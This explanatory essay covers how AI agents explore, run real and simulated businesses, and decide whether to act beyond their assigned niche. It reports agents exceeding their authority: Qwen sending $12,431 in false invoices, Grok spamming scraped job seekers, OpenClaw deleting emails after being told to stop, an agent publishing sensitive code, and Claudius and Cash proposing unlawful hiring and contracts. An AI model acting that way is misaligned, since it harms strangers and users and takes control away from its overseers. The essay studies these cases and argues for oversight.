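Training an agent to explore is most useful if the skill itself transfers. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, using a method called Paprika. They had a language model play many kinds of game that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Mastermind and Battleship. The model tried each game several times, and they trained it to prefer its more successful attempts. It then did better on kinds of game it had not trained on.

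This is evidence that a model can learn something general about gathering information, such as asking questions that split the possibilities evenly. But a game of twenty questions always has an answer, so the model gets no practice at deciding when to quit.

Training can also make exploration worse in ways that average scores don't show. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), Sanxing Chen and colleagues trained language models on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The trained models earned more than untrained ones, even in games six times as long as those in training. But they often did so by settling on a promising option sooner, and they were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring too early and get stuck with a bad option.

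### Teaching founders to test their ideas

People can learn to probe too. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 116 Italian start-ups to two versions of a course on developing a business. One version also taught founders to state the hypotheses their idea depended on and test them rigorously. These founders earned more revenue and were more likely to switch to a different idea, but were no more likely to give up in the early stages.

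A later paper by Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) pooled four randomised trials covering 759 firms. In this larger sample, founders who learned the method were more likely to drop their ideas. They also tended to make a few major changes of direction, while other founders either made none or kept changing.

The trials show that a short course can change when people stop pursuing an idea, which is the part of probing that ordinary training of AI agents is least likely to teach. The number of dropped ideas doesn't prove better judgement, because nobody knows how those ideas would have done. Founders also have a reason to stop that an ordinarily trained agent lacks, since giving up a bad idea early lets them keep their remaining savings and spend the next year on something else.

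### Agents with real money

In December 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, published a test called *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench). *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models in the test each ran five businesses they had devised themselves, with $1,000 per business.

| | Sales | Profit or loss of each business | Average |
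|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | −$256 |

Astra came first without selling anything. Andon Labs, quoted by Faisal, said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three models.

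The order of the top two could easily be due to chance. One business accounts for half of Claude's total loss, and with only five businesses each, the $114 gap between the averages is not statistically significant.

The ranking also leaves out what the businesses learned. Rescheck Desk, one of Claude's, made four sales and lost $134, while Exhibit Volume, one of Astra's, made none and lost $18. If both had continued for a year, evidence that customers would pay might have been worth much more than the $116 difference. A test that ends after 77 hours counts the money spent on a probe but not the later value of what it reveals, and training that rewards only finished tasks has a similar flaw.

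Agents in an earlier test were both reckless and idle. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. The company voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Yet almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

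The seven agents lost nearly $3,200 in total, and about $2,800 of that went to running the models. A score that counts only what an agent spends in its market can therefore miss most of the cost of a probe.

### From a simulated vending machine to a shop and a café

Agents do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, and handle late deliveries and refund requests. On one leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of $15,515 over five runs. GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524.

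The real vending machine that Andon Labs installed at Anthropic's office did poorly at first but then improved. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it had become a bit boring.

The company then tried a shop and a café. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop and the goal of making a profit. Less than two weeks after the shop opened, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September 2026, more than four months after the opening, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the shop was losing money but its staff were content.

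The café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in its first four weeks or so the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, partly on setup. Sales were about $200 a day. The same week, PYMNTS ran an optimistic headline, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). By November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. The early customers may have come partly for the novelty.

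Mona's orders show how a familiar task can depend on something that is easy to overlook. In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison, 2026). Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. A vending machine manager can buy whatever customers like at a good price because the machine sells finished goods, but a café manager also has to know what the kitchen can cook. Mona could have probed for this by messaging the staff before ordering, which would have taken little effort.

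Other mistakes had a different cause. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. An Andon Labs staff member told the Associated Press that the model forgot old orders once they fell outside the text it could process at one time. That weakness could hurt an agent in any long-running business.

This contrast is a good reason not to treat a simulated profit as a forecast for a real business, even when the tasks have the same names. But it doesn't cleanly measure transfer. The model at the top of the simulated leaderboard isn't the one that opened the café, and Andon Labs later replaced Gemini there with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. Many cafés run by people also lose money, and nobody ran an identical café for comparison.

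### What a good test needs

A test of whether agents probe sensibly should include pairs of domains that look alike but differ in a hidden cause. It should also include domains where the agent should extend its strategy immediately and others where it should stay out without probing first. Otherwise, an agent can get a perfect score by always doing the same thing.

Suppose, as before, that extending the strategy gains 100 if it transfers and loses 150 if it doesn't. Suppose also that a probe costs 10 and is right 80% of the time. The test has three equally common kinds of market, which the agent can tell apart using evidence such as a product code.

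| | 10% chance of transfer | 50% chance | 95% chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always extends | −125 | −25 | +87.5 | −20.8 |
| Never extends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always probes first | −29 | +15 | +64.5 | +16.8 |
| Probes only when it is worthwhile | 0 | +15 | +87.5 | +34.2 |

The test needs all three kinds of market to identify the agent with good judgement. With only the first kind, an agent that never does anything would tie for first place. With only the second, an agent that probes out of habit would tie for first, and with only the third, a reckless agent would. The price of a probe should vary too, because the test-first habit that Ding and colleagues found looks sensible until tests become expensive.

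The "never extends" row also shows why a score of zero can be misleading. An agent that knew every answer would average 51.7, so one that stays out of every market misses that much profit. An agent that always extends misses no profit but loses 72.5 on bad extensions. A test should report missed profits and losses separately, much as Karim and Keon separated two sources of loss, never finding a good candidate and choosing the wrong one. An owner could then see whether an agent should be more or less cautious.

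Failing to make a profit counts against an agent only if a profit was possible. MMM-Bench doesn't show whether a capable person could have made money in 77 hours with the same $1,000, so Astra's inaction may have been the best available choice. Testing a human or a simple scripted rule under the same conditions would provide a baseline for the models' results. The test also has to last long enough for a successful probe to earn back its cost.

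The hidden causes should differ between markets. If phones are always the trap, an agent will learn to avoid phones instead of looking for missing causes. Sellers might hide faults in one market, while a third of buyers might return sound goods in another. Designers should keep some markets and causes out of training and disguise familiar ones, as Karim and Keon did with the protein data. Each agent should first show that its strategy works in the home domain, so that a later failure can't be mistaken for a lack of basic skill.

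A simulation makes all of this practical, because the designers know every hidden cause and can run the test hundreds of times. But they can include only the causes they think of, and few would have thought to simulate a café without a stove. Such surprises arise naturally in real businesses, but each one happens only once. ZenML describes a compromise that Andon Labs has developed, in which a simulation starts from a copy of a real business. A tester could copy the café as it was before Mona ordered the eggs, run a hundred agents from that point, and count how many ask what the kitchen can cook.

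## Whether an agent should extend itself, and who decides

An agent can know exactly how to test the phone market and still have no right to enter it. The full argument for extending a strategy needs consent and permission as well as good prospects. It has five premises:

1. The strategy works in the home domain for known reasons.
2. Those reasons also hold in the new domain.
3. The expected gain is larger than the expected loss.
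4. The people who would bear the loss have accepted it.
5. The principal has authorised the agent to make the move.

If the five premises are independent, an agent that is 90% sure of each should be only about 59% sure that all five are true (0.9⁵). Each premise is also open to a serious objection.

### Testing the argument on phones

Nobody knows all the reasons a strategy works. The textbook agent can list several, but it may leave out a cause that never varied, such as the product code. If agents had to know every cause, they could never extend a strategy to a new domain. Doctors could see that aspirin helped patients, so they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Good results in the new domain can make up for a missing explanation, though they support a narrower conclusion. If the agent makes a profit on ten phones from private sellers and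 doesn't know why, it can conclude little about phones from repair shops.

Not all the reasons behind the textbook rule hold for phones, but the company could choose a smaller plan, such as buying only sealed phones. If 90% of those make a profit, the agent earns an average of 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 140 = $40 a phone. But a private seller who offers a sealed phone at 30% off may have stolen it, so the agent has to ask again why the remaining phones are cheap.

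The forecast of gains and losses usually comes from the agent, and most models overestimate their chances of success. Errors also add up when an agent constantly looks for opportunities. If it assesses 50 unsuitable markets a year and mistakenly approves 5% of them, it will enter two or three bad markets. The best safeguard is to compare gains and losses for the next step only. A ten-phone probe costs at most $2,300 if the company has guarded against stolen phones, so it can be justified with much less confidence than a thousand purchases. This works only if the company makes a fresh decision after the probe.

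Some of the losses may fall on people the agent never counted. If one phone in five has a battery that dies within a year, as in the earlier example, and the company offers no guarantee, it earns $20 a phone while its customers lose an average of $40. The company can't get consent from everyone a new business might affect, and few people think its rivals have to agree to competition. But it can tell buyers about the batteries before they pay. If they then offer $40 less, the company loses $20 a phone, so the business was profitable only because its customers didn't know the risk.

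Authority is often unclear, because few principals anticipate every opportunity. An instruction to resell textbooks at a profit doesn't mention phones, but a company that gives an agent money and a marketplace account may well hope it will spot other bargains. The agent can ask, but if it predicts that 93% of phones will make a profit and the true figure is 60%, a manager who says yes has approved a much riskier business than the one the agent described.

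### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four leading models on tasks where the agent could take either an authorised route or an unauthorised one. The researchers based the tasks on real cases. In one case, described in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), an agent had permission to consult a developer forum about a coding error, but instead posted there under the user's name and published sensitive code.

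The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The tasks contained known temptations, so the rate in everyday work may be lower. Across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and supporting software, agents that completed more tasks were no more or less likely to overstep, so a company can't solve the problem just by choosing a more capable agent. The agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

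Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This is a correlation, and agents may have asked more often on tasks where overstepping was less tempting.

An instruction to ask for approval can itself fail in a new domain. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but to wait for her approval before deleting any. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait apparently dropped out when the agent condensed the inbox's contents to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails and carried on after she told it to stop. A limit built into the software would have been safer. For example, if the textbook agent's payment account can be used only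 for books, the agent can't buy anything else even if it forgets the rule.

### Keep to the niche, or look for new uses

Some people think an agent should keep to its assigned niche and propose any move into a new domain to the company it works for. The company may know things the agent doesn't, such as a promise to a business partner not to sell electronics. It also has to answer for what the agent does. And if the agent stays in its niche, other people can plan around it.

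Others reply that much of a capable agent's value comes from finding uses for itself that nobody assigned. A manager who has to approve every new idea saves little time by having an agent, and may soon approve requests without reading them. Waiting for approval can also mean missing bargains, which sell within minutes. An agent that never tries anything can't discover a better business, though it may look prudent, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it won MMM-Bench without making a sale.

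How often an agent should ask depends on what the answer is worth. Suppose a manager notices half of all bad ideas, never blocks a good one, and needs $10 worth of time to answer. On average, asking saves half the loss from a mistake, multiplied by the chance of making one.

| Decision | Chance that it is a mistake | Loss if it is | Average saving from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one phone | 5% | $140 | $3.50 |
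| Buy one phone | 40% | $140 | $28 |
| Buy a thousand phones | 40% | $50,000 | $10,000 |

Asking before every phone deal is wasteful if the agent is right 95% of the time, but asking before it starts dealing in phones is clearly worthwhile. The two positions are therefore closer than they seem, and differ mostly on three points.

Whether an agent should ask first depends partly on whether its mistakes can be reversed. If it can return a bad phone and lose only $10 in postage, asking saves at most $2 even when 40% of its choices are mistakes. It also depends on whose money is at risk. A company can decide in advance to risk its own money and let the agent act without asking, but it can't accept losses on its customers' behalf.

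The hardest disagreement is over how far to trust the agent's assessment of itself. An agent that puts its chance of a mistake at 5% will calculate that asking about a phone saves only $3.50 on average, and won't ask. If the true chance is 40%, asking would have saved $28 on average. An overconfident agent therefore skips the question in the cases where an answer would help most.

For this reason, the agent shouldn't be the only judge of when to ask. The company can require it to ask whenever it meets a new type of goods, a new place or a new kind of contract, however confident it is. Within those limits the agent can work freely, and the company can widen them one kind of goods at a time as results come in. The agent can still search anywhere and propose whatever it finds. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar division for its always-on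 agents, called dots, in which users give the agents goals and define what they may do on their own.

### Project Vend

Claudius, a version of Claude that managed a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made both kinds of mistake. Anthropic and Andon Labs set up the shop for an experiment called Project Vend, and Claudius's instructions allowed it to sell more than ordinary snacks and drinks. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, other employees wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without doing any research. Anthropic reports that the steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying a lot of cubes to sell for less than they had cost. Yet when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, which Claudius was also allowed to sell, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

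Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) opened shops in New York and London in its second phase, with newer models and better tools. The people running the experiment, not Claudius, chose to expand in response to demand from staff outside San Francisco, who felt left out. The report jokes that a cynic might object, since the business couldn't yet reliably make a profit on even its most wanted items.

Expanding to New York and London was reasonable because the organisers wanted to learn how an AI shopkeeper behaves, the shops were small, and the people who approved the expansion were the ones running the project. If the aim had been to make money, there would have been a case against it, since nobody had established that the original shop worked and there was little reason to expect the same methods to work in two more cities. Weeks with a loss became rare as the second phase went on, but the published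 profit figures combine all the locations, so they don't show how the two new shops did.

The project also gave Claudius an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. An engineer then asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the shop would pay the difference if they cost more than $0.65 a pound. If they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop the difference.

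The shop would have been betting on the price of onions it would never handle, though the deal looked like bulk buying and Cash described it that way. The Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans this kind of contract. Cash cancelled the plan after another member of staff pointed out the law.

Claudius misjudged its authority as well as the law. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour. Another employee had to explain that Claudius couldn't employ anyone and that the wage was below California's legal minimum.

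Required procedures helped more than the AI manager did. In the first phase, Claudius had often answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The organisers then instructed it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most, though it can't fully isolate the effect because the models and tools changed too.

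A procedure catches only the mistakes its designer thought of. Checking prices wouldn't have stopped the onion contract, since Cash had already researched two suppliers and planned to get exact quotes. A question about the type of deal, such as "Has the shop ever signed a contract like this?", might have stopped it even if nobody knew about the law.

Cash reduced discounts by about 80%, but it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suggests that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Cash's approval was therefore a poor substitute for a person's.

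### What the developers' rules say

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), Anthropic's current guidance for its general-access models, holds a model to a higher standard when it acts without instructions than when it follows them. It gives the example of a financial adviser who puts a client's money into bad investments unasked, and who is more to blame than one who does so on the client's orders. It also says that when a user asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude spots others, it should mention them but need not repair them. By the same reasoning, the textbook agent should tell the company about cheap phones but not buy any.

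Claude should admit when it is uncertain or lacks knowledge, and should express no more confidence than it has. Askell and colleagues add that Claude often sees only part of a situation and can't always check claims or consult colleagues, so they want it to lean strongly towards conventional, expected behaviour. If it has doubts, it should raise them before it starts, as a surgeon should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through. But they also list checking in "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" as a fault.

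OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, but they must also stay true to what people intend and accept human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that a model should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity the user might want. It may predict what the user would choose, but it shouldn't treat the prediction as "a decision the user has already made". An agent therefore shouldn't buy phones just because it predicts that the company would agree.

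A model also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating, so an agent limited to books couldn't have another agent buy phones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the revised Spec, models should be truthful about what they know and what they are unsure of.

Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement, while Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action. For the phones, both approaches lead the agent to mention the opportunity and ask. The Spec now lets a user explicitly override the rule that a model should control and communicate its side effects, a change that Mowshowitz regrets.

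Published rules describe what the developers intend, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always follow them. The test of agents' authority included a model from each company and took place before OpenAI's October revision.

### Whether a probe needs permission

A probe risks small losses to avoid larger ones, and an agent should be free to run one when it involves only free research. Reading phone listings and past sales is an ordinary part of a reseller's work, and an agent that asked first would be a nuisance.

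Buying ten phones is different, because it spends $2,300 of the company's money on goods the company never mentioned. A small budget limits only financial losses. The first onion contract would have broken the law, even though it was small enough to seem like a good test, had a fixed end date, and would have left the shop owing just $260 if the price of onions had doubled. Calling something a test also doesn't make its effects less real. Under the revised Model Spec, a model should treat its side effects as real even when a task appears to be a simulation or an evaluation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

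The company can avoid repeated requests by approving a budget for probes in advance. It might allow $3,000 every three months for any kind of goods on a list that a person has checked for legal problems. The cap has to cover all the probes together. Otherwise an agent could run an entire phone business as a series of probes, and twenty ten-phone probes would cost up to $46,000.

An agent that has permission to run a probe still needs separate permission to scale up. When it asks to buy a thousand phones, it should report every result, including the phones that lost money, and the company should compare the results with the pass mark set beforehand. The person who decides should also be free to say no after a good result, because the company may not want to be in the phone business.

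### Many copies, one mistake

Suppose 100 dealers consider the phone trade, each has a 20% chance of wrongly entering it, and each mistake costs $10,000. If the dealers are people who judge independently, about 20 will lose money, and the chance that 40 or more will is below one in 100,000. If all 100 are copies of one model that judge alike, there is a 20% chance that they all enter and lose $1 million in total. The average total loss is $200,000 in both cases. But a marketplace that could handle complaints about 20 bad dealers might not cope with 100, and an insurer might not either.

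In practice, the average loss would probably be higher with the copies. People enter a market at different times, so the rest can learn from the first to lose money. Copies may all enter at once, before any of them has a loss to report. Real copies have different instructions and records, so they don't always judge alike, but sometimes they do, as the Claude agents did when they all bought the same chipmaker's shares.

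Copies are also poor reviewers of one another. An independent reviewer that catches half of all mistakes would cut the 20% error rate to 10%. If the reviewer misses the same mistakes as the first agent, the rate stays at 20%, but the company may feel safer because two agents agreed. Askell and colleagues cite the duplication of errors across conversations as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement.

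The one advantage of shared judgement is that a single correction can fix every copy, while a hundred people would each have to learn the lesson separately. This helps only if someone finds the mistake before most of the copies have made it. A company that runs 100 copies can let one of them test phones while the others wait, which puts $2,300 at risk instead of $230,000. But if 100 companies run one copy each, none of them can see that the others are about to make the same move. The model's developer or the marketplace is more likely to notice the pattern, so one of them may have to warn the companies or slow the agents down.
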